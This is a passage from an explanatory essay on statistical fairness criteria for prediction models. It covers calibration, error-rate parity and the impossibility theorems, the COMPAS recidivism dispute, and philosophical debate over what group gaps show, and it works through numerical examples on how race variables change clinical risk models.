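The invented model fails predictive parity, because 50% of the people it flags in one group have the disease, against 31% in the other. Predictive parity is easy to confuse with equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, because both concern flagged people who have the disease. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes predictive parity correctly in words but prints the formula for equal opportunity.

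**Calibration within groups** requires each predicted risk to match the observed frequency in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r, for every predicted risk r

Chouldechova uses a weaker version without the final "= r". If 40% of the people in each group with a predicted risk of 30% fell ill, the model would satisfy her version, even though it would underestimate their risk equally across groups. The invented model fails both versions until its developers correct it.

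A calibrated model can still fail predictive parity, because the people it flags in one group may be further above the threshold than those it flags in the other. In the simulation by Ladin and colleagues, where every predicted risk was correct, the reported rates imply positive predictive values of about 14% in the lower-risk group and 18% in the higher-risk group.

### Criteria that concern inputs and individuals

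**Fairness through unawareness** requires only that a model not explicitly use protected attributes such as race or sex. An auditor can check this from the list of inputs alone. However, other inputs may carry the same information. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of a lender that uses applicants' postcodes, which can reveal race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that removing protected attributes therefore does not guarantee equal treatment.

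Equal results do not guarantee fairness. Ferrara describes a model that favours one of two groups on one feature and penalises it on another. The effects cancel out, so both groups receive the same share of positive decisions.

**Individual fairness** requires similar people to receive similar predictions. Researchers usually express it as a Lipschitz condition:

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, D measures how different their predictions are, and L is a constant. Suppose d is the difference in blood pressure and L is half a percentage point of risk per unit. The predicted risks of patients with pressures of 130 and 134 may then differ by at most two percentage points. Decisions based on a model that meets this condition can still violate it, because a decision threshold can fall between two very similar patients.

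Whether the condition allows a demographic input depends on how the distance d is defined. Benítez-Peña and colleagues measure similarity by non-sensitive features alone. A man and a woman who match on all of those features are at distance zero, so the model must give them the same prediction. But Popoola and Sheppard say d should express expert knowledge about which differences are relevant. A cardiologist might count sex as relevant, and the model could then use it.

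**Counterfactual fairness** requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group:

Ŷ(G ← A, U) = Ŷ(G ← B, U)

The arrow means setting the person's group to A or B in a causal model, and U stands for background characteristics that group membership does not affect. When the group changes, so does anything it affects.

Suppose an exam score equals ability, minus five points for members of group B because their schools are worse. A model that uses the raw score is unfair by this criterion, since the same person would have scored five points more as a member of A. Adding five points to every B score fixes this, but the model then needs group membership as an input. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a simpler version, in which only the recorded group changes and all other inputs stay the same. Under that version, using the raw score is fair, and adding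 the five points is unfair unless the criterion allows a five-point difference. The choice of version can therefore determine whether a model may, or even must, use a demographic variable.

### What each criterion says about demographic inputs

The group criteria concern a model's results, so they permit demographic inputs but do not require them. A model that gave everyone the same prediction would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds without any inputs, but it would be useless. Useful models, however, often need group membership to meet a group criterion. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that if a model's predictions depend on group membership, an adjustment that removes the dependence must take group membership into account. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that using a separate threshold for each group can equalise error rates.

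| Criterion | Invented model | Demographic input |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Depends on its inputs | Forbids it |
| Demographic parity | Fails: 32% and 26% flagged | Permits it; equal shares often require group-specific thresholds |
| Equalized odds | Holds: 80% and 20% in both groups | Permits it; correcting unequal error rates often requires it |
| Equal opportunity | Holds: 80% in both groups | Permits it; correcting unequal sensitivity often requires it |
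| Predictive parity | Fails: 50% and 31% | Permits it; correcting unequal predictive values often requires it |
| Calibration within groups | Fails: 41% predicted for flagged people, 50% and 31% observed | Permits it; requires it if other predictors miss a difference between groups |
| Individual fairness | Depends on the measure of similarity | Forbids it if the measure ignores group; otherwise may permit it |
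| Counterfactual fairness | Depends on the causal model | Permits it if group has no net effect on the prediction; may require it to undo the group's effect on other inputs |

An auditor needs to know people's race to compare a model's error rates between racial groups, even if the model never uses race.

### Why equal error rates conflict with predictive parity

The invented model has equal error rates but unequal predictive values. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between groups, a model cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values, except in special cases.

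Rearranging the first section's formula for positive predictive value (PPV) gives Chouldechova's identity for the false positive rate (FPR) in a group with base rate p:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.111 × 2.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group B. The first factor is smaller in group B because the disease is rarer there, so the second factor has to be larger for the rates to be equal, which means a lower predictive value.

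If the clinic also wants a predictive value of 50% in group B without missing more cases, the false positive rate in B must fall to 0.111 × 1 × 0.8, or 8.9%, which means 80 false alarms instead of 180. That would take better information about the members of B. A higher threshold for B might also reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more cases. With the better information, healthy people in A would be more than twice as likely as those in B to receive a false alarm.

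*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two exceptions, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. Under the identity, the second exception is slightly broader, because a model that never flags a healthy person has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, even if it misses many cases. If it flags half of the cases in each group and nobody else, predictive parity and equalized odds both hold, although the base rates differ. But 11% of the people it does not flag in A have the disease, compared with 5% in B, so a negative result means different things in the two groups.

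Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. The share of a group that the model flags is

FPR + p × (sensitivity − FPR).

If both error rates are equal across groups, the shares flagged differ by the gap in base rates times (sensitivity − false positive rate). For the invented model, this is 0.1 × 0.6, or six percentage points. The shares are equal only if the base rates are equal or if sensitivity equals the false positive rate, which would make flagging no better than chance.

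Bargh and colleagues reach the same conclusion and illustrate it with an imaginary bank that selects mortgage applications for review. Among applicants, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay on time. In one version of the example, the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. Demographic parity and equalized odds both hold, but selected applicants are no more likely to repay than the rest. They recommend checking whether base rates differ before using demographic parity as a test of fairness.

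### The conflict for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once a threshold has divided people into flagged and unflagged. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the risk estimates themselves. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- the same average predicted risk in both groups among people who have the outcome
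- the same average predicted risk in both groups among people who do not

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the average predicted risk equals the base rate p. Let y be the average risk given to people with the outcome and x the average given to people without it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

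If the second and third conditions hold, x and y are the same for both groups. In the invented example, x must equal both 0.25 × (1 − y) and 0.111 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every case has a predicted risk of 100% and everyone else has a predicted risk of 0%.

The invented model is an example of imperfect prediction. Before the developers corrected it, the model was miscalibrated, but its average predicted risk was the same in groups A and B, at 34% for people with the disease and 11% for people without it. After the correction, the average for people with the disease is 41% in A and 25% in B, and the average for people without it is 15% in A and 8% in B.

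When base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold together. One way is to give everyone the same risk, although Kleinberg and colleagues note that this is not very informative. A model can come close to satisfying all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to models whether or not they use group membership, and also to estimates made by people. Adding or removing a demographic variable can change which condition fails, but cannot make all three hold.

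Smola and Smola (2026) note in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already found similar conflicts between definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests. They also prove that passing any finite list of criteria does not show that a model is fair. Suppose everyone in one group has a risk of 20%, while half of another group has a risk of 10% and half has 30%. The average risks are equal, but at a threshold of 25% the model flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. More generally, if the data for two groups differ, some comparison will reveal the difference, even if none of those on the list does.

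Smola and Smola call the largest difference that remains "residual unfairness", which again makes the difference unfair by definition. If the patients in one group are older, their data will differ, but that does not mean a model treats either group unfairly. The theorem does show that an auditor cannot rule out every difference with a fixed set of tests.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead treats base rates as changeable. It considers people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how a classifier will treat them. By changing the rewards that depend on the classification, a designer can bring the groups' compliance rates together, which makes predictive parity and equal error rates compatible. If compliance is generally more burdensome for one group, this works only with higher stakes for that group. The result is consistent with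 the impossibility theorems because the approach removes the difference in base rates. It offers little help with a disease that patients cannot choose to avoid.

### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems followed a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It scores each person from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, race is not an input, so COMPAS satisfies fairness through unawareness.

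In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS tool was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses data on people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. They counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested and jailed them for a new offence within two years, so the measure depended on arrests and not on crime itself.

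| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk COMPAS score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data supported both sides' figures. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but its error rates differed across all cut-offs.

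The identity shows how much the base rates matter. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and sensitivity for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants, whose base rate was 51%, compared with 23% for white defendants, whose base rate was 39%. Northpointe could have reduced this gap by accepting different predictive values for the two groups, or by flagging a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

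These figures use the standard false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes it as the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, which is 1 − PPV. That share is 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, which reverses the gap in the standard rate.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset also included too many reoffenders, so the overall two-year recidivism rate should have been 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The error changes the base rates and predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

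The two sides gave priority to different people. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a high score is to reoffend, which predictive value measures. In its response to Northpointe, ProPublica considered the tool from the perspective of defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also ties the choice of criterion to the decision. It favours equal false positive rates for detention, because each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. It suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and it favours calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold.

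## Whether a statistical gap between groups shows unfairness

ProPublica and Northpointe largely agreed on the COMPAS figures but disagreed about whether unequal false positive rates wronged Black defendants. Philosophers have since debated what such gaps show in general. If fairness requires equal error rates, every model with unequal rates is unfair. But unequal rates could instead be only evidence of unfairness, and further facts might show that a model with unequal rates is fair.

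### Hedden's coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) tests statistical criteria of fairness on a case that seems to involve no unfairness. Everyone receives a weighted coin at random and goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

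| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm satisfies calibration within groups but fails the other ten criteria that Hedden considers, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The gaps arise because room A's coins are easier to predict. Unequal base rates cannot be the cause, because half of the coins land heads in each room.

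Hedden argues that if a criterion is necessary for fairness, every fair algorithm must meet it. The coin algorithm is fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant information, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. It fails ten criteria, so none of them is necessary for fairness. This conclusion covers only the predictions, which someone might still use unfairly.

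Hedden has a separate reason for thinking calibration may be necessary for fairness. Without it, the same score would correspond to different chances in the two rooms, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their room. But calibration is not enough. In the invented example from the first section, a clinic could make calibrated predictions of 20% for everyone in group A and 10% for everyone in group B. With a threshold of 15%, it would treat all of A and none of B, even if it had a test that could find the sick people in both.

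Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines unlabelled coins in two rooms, where every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. An algorithm can then be calibrated for both rooms only if it takes the room into account. Hedden would rather give up the requirement to ignore groups than give up calibration.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings a model trained only to predict well will be roughly calibrated within groups. They also prove that the closer its predictions come to the best possible, the more it violates demographic parity and equalized odds.

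### Are people like coins?

One objection to the coin case is that nothing is at stake in the rooms. Hedden replies that even if the scores determined payments to people, there would be no unfairness based on rooms. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, accept that the original case is not unfair, but think it starts to seem unfair if the game is repeated with benefits and burdens attached, and more so against a background of injustice. In their view, a simplified case can leave out the features that make real cases unjust. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises another reply to Hedden, in which Viganò and colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness criteria.

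Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room membership, has been a basis of oppression and affects people's characteristics and behaviour. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, whatever the groups. The rooms example does not refute the narrower claim that error rates must be equal between groups with a history of injustice, because the rooms have no such history. A counterexample to that claim would be a fair algorithm with unequal error rates between, say, races, but critics would dispute its fairness.

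### Different risks under one threshold

In the simulation by Ladin and colleagues, error rates differed between the groups even though every predicted risk was correct, because a larger share of one group was above the threshold. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. Hedden traces it to work by Ian Ayres on racial disparities in policing, and credits Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel with bringing it into the debate about algorithms.

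A hypothetical clinic treats everyone with a risk of at least 20%. Each patient's risk is either 5% or 30%, and the model estimates every risk correctly.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| At 5% risk | 800 | 400 |
| At 30% risk (treated) | 200 | 600 |
| Cases | 100 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 53% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |

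With correct risks, the expected false positive rate is

FPR = (sum of 1 − p over treated people) / (sum of 1 − p over everyone),

where p is a person's risk. For older patients, this is (600 × 0.70) / (600 × 0.70 + 400 × 0.95), or 420 / 800. To bring this down to the younger patients' rate, the clinic would have to refuse treatment to about 420 of the 600 older patients at 30% risk, while treating every younger patient with the same risk.

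Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore compare people at the margin. They hold that the least risky person the model flags in one group should be as risky as the least risky person it flags in the other. The clinic meets this standard. The standard is hard to apply in practice, because a person's estimated risk depends on which characteristics the model uses. Hedden notes that people will always disagree about which characteristics it should use, and so about who is at the margin.

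### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" whatever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it cannot, because everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives everyone a score of 8 out of 10. The table shows how many people in each of eight equal-sized groups actually have the outcome.

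| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the average is 80% among Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her chance is 80% as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a 20-year-old white woman. Calibration does not determine which figure to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

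Checking calibration for more groups does not fully solve the problem. An imperfect algorithm always fails for some group, even if that group is just the people it is wrong about. And if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up the person's chance directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score. Hu argues that even if calibration is only meant to ensure that scores mean the same thing on average, this is little comfort to an individual. Hu raises the same problem for other criteria that use group statistics to judge how an algorithm treats individuals.

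Hu undermines one reason for valuing calibration and leaves open whether there are others. Another reason is that miscalibration can reveal a correctable mistake. A doctor who knows that only 67.5% of women with Emily's score have the outcome should not tell her that her risk is 80%, even though 67.5% may not be the best estimate for her either.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, questions whether fairness requires calibration. Suppose past sexism has left more men than women qualified for a job. Employers make the same kinds of mistakes about both sexes, so a man they judge qualified is more likely to be qualified than a woman they judge qualified. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks fairness gives no reason to correct these assessments, which would mean marking women down. If miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, it is hard to see why it would be unfair in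 sentencing.

The comparison is less persuasive for medicine. Job applicants compete, so a woman may gain from an assessment that is too favourable. A patient usually gains nothing from a wrong estimate of her own risk, because she may receive treatment she does not need or miss treatment she does need. That is a reason to want calibrated predictions in medicine even if fairness does not require them.

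### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a different criterion in 2022, called base rate tracking. The gap between two groups' average scores should equal the gap between their base rates:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, sets two requirements for the gap in scores between groups. It should be no larger than the gap in base rates, so that groups are treated differently only as much as they differ. It should also be no smaller. Eva thinks it would be clearly unfair to women, for example, if they reoffended much less often than men but had similar predicted risks.

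The uncorrected model from the first section violates the second requirement. Its average predicted risk is 16% in group A and 14% in group B, although the base rates are 20% and 10%. Correcting its calibration fixes this, because the average score in a calibrated group equals the base rate. But a model can meet the requirement without being calibrated. If it overestimated everyone's risk by ten points, it would still track base rates.

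The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives airport screening as a counterexample to the second requirement. Airports scan everyone's bags although some passengers are more likely than others to carry forbidden items, and many people would think it unfair to single out the riskier ones. Fairness can therefore require decisions that ignore real differences in risk. But Eva's criterion applies to risk scores, not decisions. An airport could estimate passengers' risks accurately and still scan everyone, so the example doesn't settle whether risk scores should reflect base rates.

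Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Hu discusses an example that Eva used against calibration, in which an insurer's algorithm scores four equally large groups of drivers by their credit record.

| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young and old drivers have the same average risk (3.75%) and the same average score (7.5%), so the scores track base rates. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups. Hu objects that it doubles the score of young drivers with bad credit, although credit does not predict a young driver's risk. That seems unfair to them even if other young drivers benefit.

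Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration, but it does not escape the impossibility theorems. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, consider a version of equalized odds that compares average scores. Let f be the average score of people without the outcome, g the average shortfall from 100% among people with it, and μ the base rate. Then

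average score − μ = f − μ(f + g).

If f and g are the same in both groups, the left side can be the same only if μ is also the same, or if f and g are both zero, which means perfect prediction.

### Equal care

Other philosophers think the unfairness of a decision lies in the attitudes behind it. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much a decision maker cares about people in one group compared with another, rather than on the outcomes for each group. Differences in concern show up as differences in decision thresholds.

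As in the ADNEX example, a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. A 20% threshold implies that it is only four times as bad. A surgeon who uses 10% for men and 20% for women, when the operation is equally risky and useful for both, is giving less weight to women's missed cancers. Different thresholds need not show less concern for one group when mistakes harm the groups differently, and the philosopher Robert Long argues that the thresholds should differ in that case. High bail, for instance, may be a heavier burden for people who are already disadvantaged.

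Babic and Johnson King look for unequal care by comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and treat a difference as prima facie evidence of unfairness. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman also considers a difference only suggestive, because the ratio depends on base rates. For example, the clinic applies the same threshold to younger and older patients, but its ratio is 3.5 among younger patients (140 false positives to 40 false negatives) and 21 among older patients (420 to 20). When the thresholds are known, they are better evidence of whether groups receive equal care than the errors are.

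### Avoidable inaccuracy

A decision maker can apply one threshold to everyone and still rely on a model that works badly for some people. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones. They apply this standard to the model itself, separately from whether the decisions people make with it are just.

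Imagine a diagnostic test whose developers studied mostly members of one group. The clinic treats everyone with a risk of at least 30%.

| | Well-served group | Poorly served group |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 200 people at 80% risk | 400 people at 35% risk |
| Negative test | 800 people at 5% risk | 600 people at 10% risk |
| Cases | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 32.5% |

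Statistically, this case closely resembles the two rooms. The risks are calibrated, the base rates are equal and the same threshold applies to both groups, but the risks in one group are harder to tell apart. The cases differ morally because the developers could have studied more people from the poorly served group, whereas no algorithm could improve on the coins' labels. The gap in error rates reveals this problem, even though the risks are calibrated.

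Lazar and Stone consider the wrong less serious if the gap is a statistical artefact, and more serious if it comes from past injustice or if a powerful organisation endorses the model. They do not define "disproportionate" exactly, so people could disagree about how much accuracy for one group to give up to improve accuracy for another. Their principle also requires evidence that a better model is possible, which error rates alone cannot provide.

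The principle may not cover every injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) examines two crime-forecasting algorithms that both track crime patterns and, in an unjust society, harm some groups more than others. It concludes that no prevailing theory, including predictive justice, fully explains why the two seem morally different.

### Errors and welfare

Some economists object that most definitions of bias and fairness reflect the interests of the decision maker. A lender that cares only about profit will lend to everyone whose chance of repaying is above the break-even point. On a common economic definition, the lender is biased only if it departs from this rule, for example by requiring women to have a higher chance of repaying. But under this rule, it doesn't matter how much a loan would help the borrower. Two applicants just below the cut-off are treated the same, even if one wants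 the money for a holiday and the other will lose a business without it.

Closing a gap does not necessarily help anyone either. The clinic in the last example could equalise sensitivity by ignoring 25 of the 200 positive tests in the well-served group. It would then find 140 cases in each group, but 20 more sick people would go untreated and nobody in the poorly served group would be better off.

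These economists propose studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. This requires comparing what happens to people with what would have happened under another policy, which is harder than counting errors. It also requires deciding how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Some unfairness may not reduce welfare, as in Stinson's example of film recommendations based on a stereotype.

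### When equal treatment is the mistake

Some metrics count any difference in treatment between groups as bias. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded ignoring group differences. But ignoring them can produce obvious errors. Google's Gemini, for example, recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

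Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half of the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. One question asks which headwear a shop with a no-headwear rule might refuse to allow at an interview. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. They use two measures:

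- **Difference awareness** is the share of correct answers to questions that call for a distinction.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those correct answers, divided by that number plus the number of times the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike.

A model might be tested on 1,000 cases where groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should be treated the same. If it correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the first set and wrongly does so in 200 of the second, its difference awareness is 60%, and 75% of the distinctions it makes are correct. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of zero, although it would get a perfect score on a test that counts every difference as bias.

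Four of the sets concern facts or law, and four depend on values. One of the value-based sets is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. People who oppose such efforts will reject the official answer, and Wang and colleagues let users choose the sets whose values they share. Even a correct answer about the law does not show that the law is fair. US conscription has applied only to men, and a model's answers should reflect this, but someone might still think the law unfair.

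A model that scores poorly may still be able to recognise relevant differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models often fall back on equal treatment as a simpler rule. They asked ten models to decide whether group membership mattered in the situation before answering. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. However, giving the models the correct answer to the first step did not always improve their final answers.

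### What a gap is evidence of

Hedden accepts that violating a statistical fairness criterion can be prima facie evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on which explanations remain plausible. A gap in error rates can have several causes, which call for different checks.

| Possible cause | What to check | When it suggests unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are distributed differently | Calibration in each group, and whether the threshold is the same | If injustice caused the difference in risk, though the model may not be at fault |
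| Predictions are wrong for one group | Calibration in that group | If the errors lead to worse treatment and someone could correct them |
| The data are less informative for one group | Whether more data or better measurements would help | If the group is disadvantaged and the inaccuracy is avoidable |
| Thresholds differ | The costs and benefits of treatment in each group | If equal interests receive unequal weight |
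| Recorded outcomes are wrong | An independent measure of the outcome | If the records make one group seem more dangerous or less in need |

A statistical gap between groups can have several causes at once. In the COMPAS case, different base rates explain part of the gap in false positives, but they cannot establish whether arrests fairly measured reoffending.

The cause of a gap also affects where to intervene. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for all low earners. If a model correctly predicts more illness in a deprived group, better housing or extra care might improve the group's health, but making the predictions less accurate would not. Hedden adds that when such remedies are politically impossible or beyond the developers' power, there can be good reason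 to change even a fair algorithm.

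## What a demographic variable does inside a model

The labels on Hedden's coins gave each coin's true chance of landing heads. Patients have no such labels, so developers of clinical models estimate risk from medical records. Adding race, sex or age to a model can make its estimates more or less accurate, depending largely on how well the records reflect patients' health.

### Averaging over groups

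Suppose the records are accurate. Among patients who are alike on every other predictor, 6% of group A and 12% of group B will develop a disease, and one in five of these patients belongs to B. A race-unaware model has to give them all the same risk, and the best single figure is the average:

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 12% = 7.2%

In general, for patients with the same other predictors,

race-unaware risk = (1 − w) × risk in A + w × risk in B,

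where w is group B's share of those patients. This can differ from B's share of the population. If high blood pressure starts earlier in B, for example, w will be larger among young patients with high blood pressure.

The average overstates the risk in A by 1.2 percentage points and understates the risk in B by 4.8. The minority's error is larger because the average is closer to the majority's risk. If only 2% of these patients belonged to B, the model would predict 6.12% for everyone, just over half of B's true risk. Across all patients the errors cancel, as in the invented model from the first section, so only a calibration check within each group would reveal them. If B had the lower risk, the model would overstate it instead.

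*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) describes a diabetes risk model based on 477,558 patients, 94.3% of them white. The version without sensitive attributes underpredicted risk for Asian and Black patients and those of other ethnicities, compared with the other versions. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* examines a model that helps decide how often women have screening. Without race and ethnicity, the model overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. Calibration was best for every group when the model included them, and it then identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and white women who would.

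### Recurrence of colorectal cancer

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, tested the effect of race on several measures. They studied 4,230 Southern California patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health organisation, who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. Their models predicted the risk that the cancer would return within three years, which can guide how closely doctors monitor a patient.

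Khor and colleagues fit one model without race and ethnicity and another that included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. They tested each model on patients whose data they had not used to fit it. They set the risk threshold at 5% because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
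|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
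| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

The error rates changed as we would expect from averaging. White patients had the lowest recurrence rate, so adding race lowered their predicted risks and raised everyone else's. As a result, the model missed more recurrences among white patients and fewer in the other groups, while false alarms fell among white patients and rose in the other groups. The overall share of missed recurrences hardly changed, from 7.2% without race to 7.3% with it.

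Adding race improved calibration for Black patients. The model without race gave predictions that were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. The calibration slope for this group fell from 1.51 to 1.09 when race was added. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved fairness on multiple measures, but the results were more mixed at the 5% threshold. The gap in missed recurrences between the best and worst groups narrowed from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, while the gap in false positive rates widened from 5.6 to 17.8. Some of the numbers are also small, and the fall in missed recurrences among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, from 10.0% to 1.6%, represents about five people.

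The table also gives net benefit, which counts the recurrences a model detects and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. It is shown as a percentage of the highest achievable value. Adding race lowered it slightly overall, from 65.4% to 64.6%. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone would have scored 67.5%, higher than either model.

Khor and colleagues also tried giving race a larger role, by letting it change the effect of every predictor or by fitting a separate model for each group. These models brought the groups' rates of missed recurrence closer together, but they ranked patients less accurately. The chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with recurrence than to one without it (the AUROC) fell from 0.75 to 0.73. Accuracy probably fell because a separate model for 490 patients, though less biased towards the majority, gives estimates that vary more from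 sample to sample. Shrinking was worthwhile for the clinic with nine blood-pressure readings for the same reason.

### Proxies for a missing variable

Inputs that correlate with race, such as the postcodes in the lending example, partly restore the missing variable.

Suppose 1,000 patients with an average risk of 7.2%, 800 in A and 200 in B, live in two districts. Group membership still determines their risk, at 6% in A and 12% in B, and the district makes no further difference. A model that includes the district but not the group gives these predictions:

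| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in A | 40 | 760 |
| Patients in B | 160 | 40 |
| B's share | 80% | 5% |
| Predicted risk | 10.8% | 6.3% |

The average prediction for members of B rises from 7.2% to 9.9%, which corrects more than half of the error. For members of A it falls to 6.5%. But the 40 members of A in the north now have a predicted risk of 10.8%, though their true risk is 6%, and the prediction for the 40 members of B in the south is even lower than before. A proxy can improve the estimates for a group as a whole while making them worse for members who do not fit the usual pattern.

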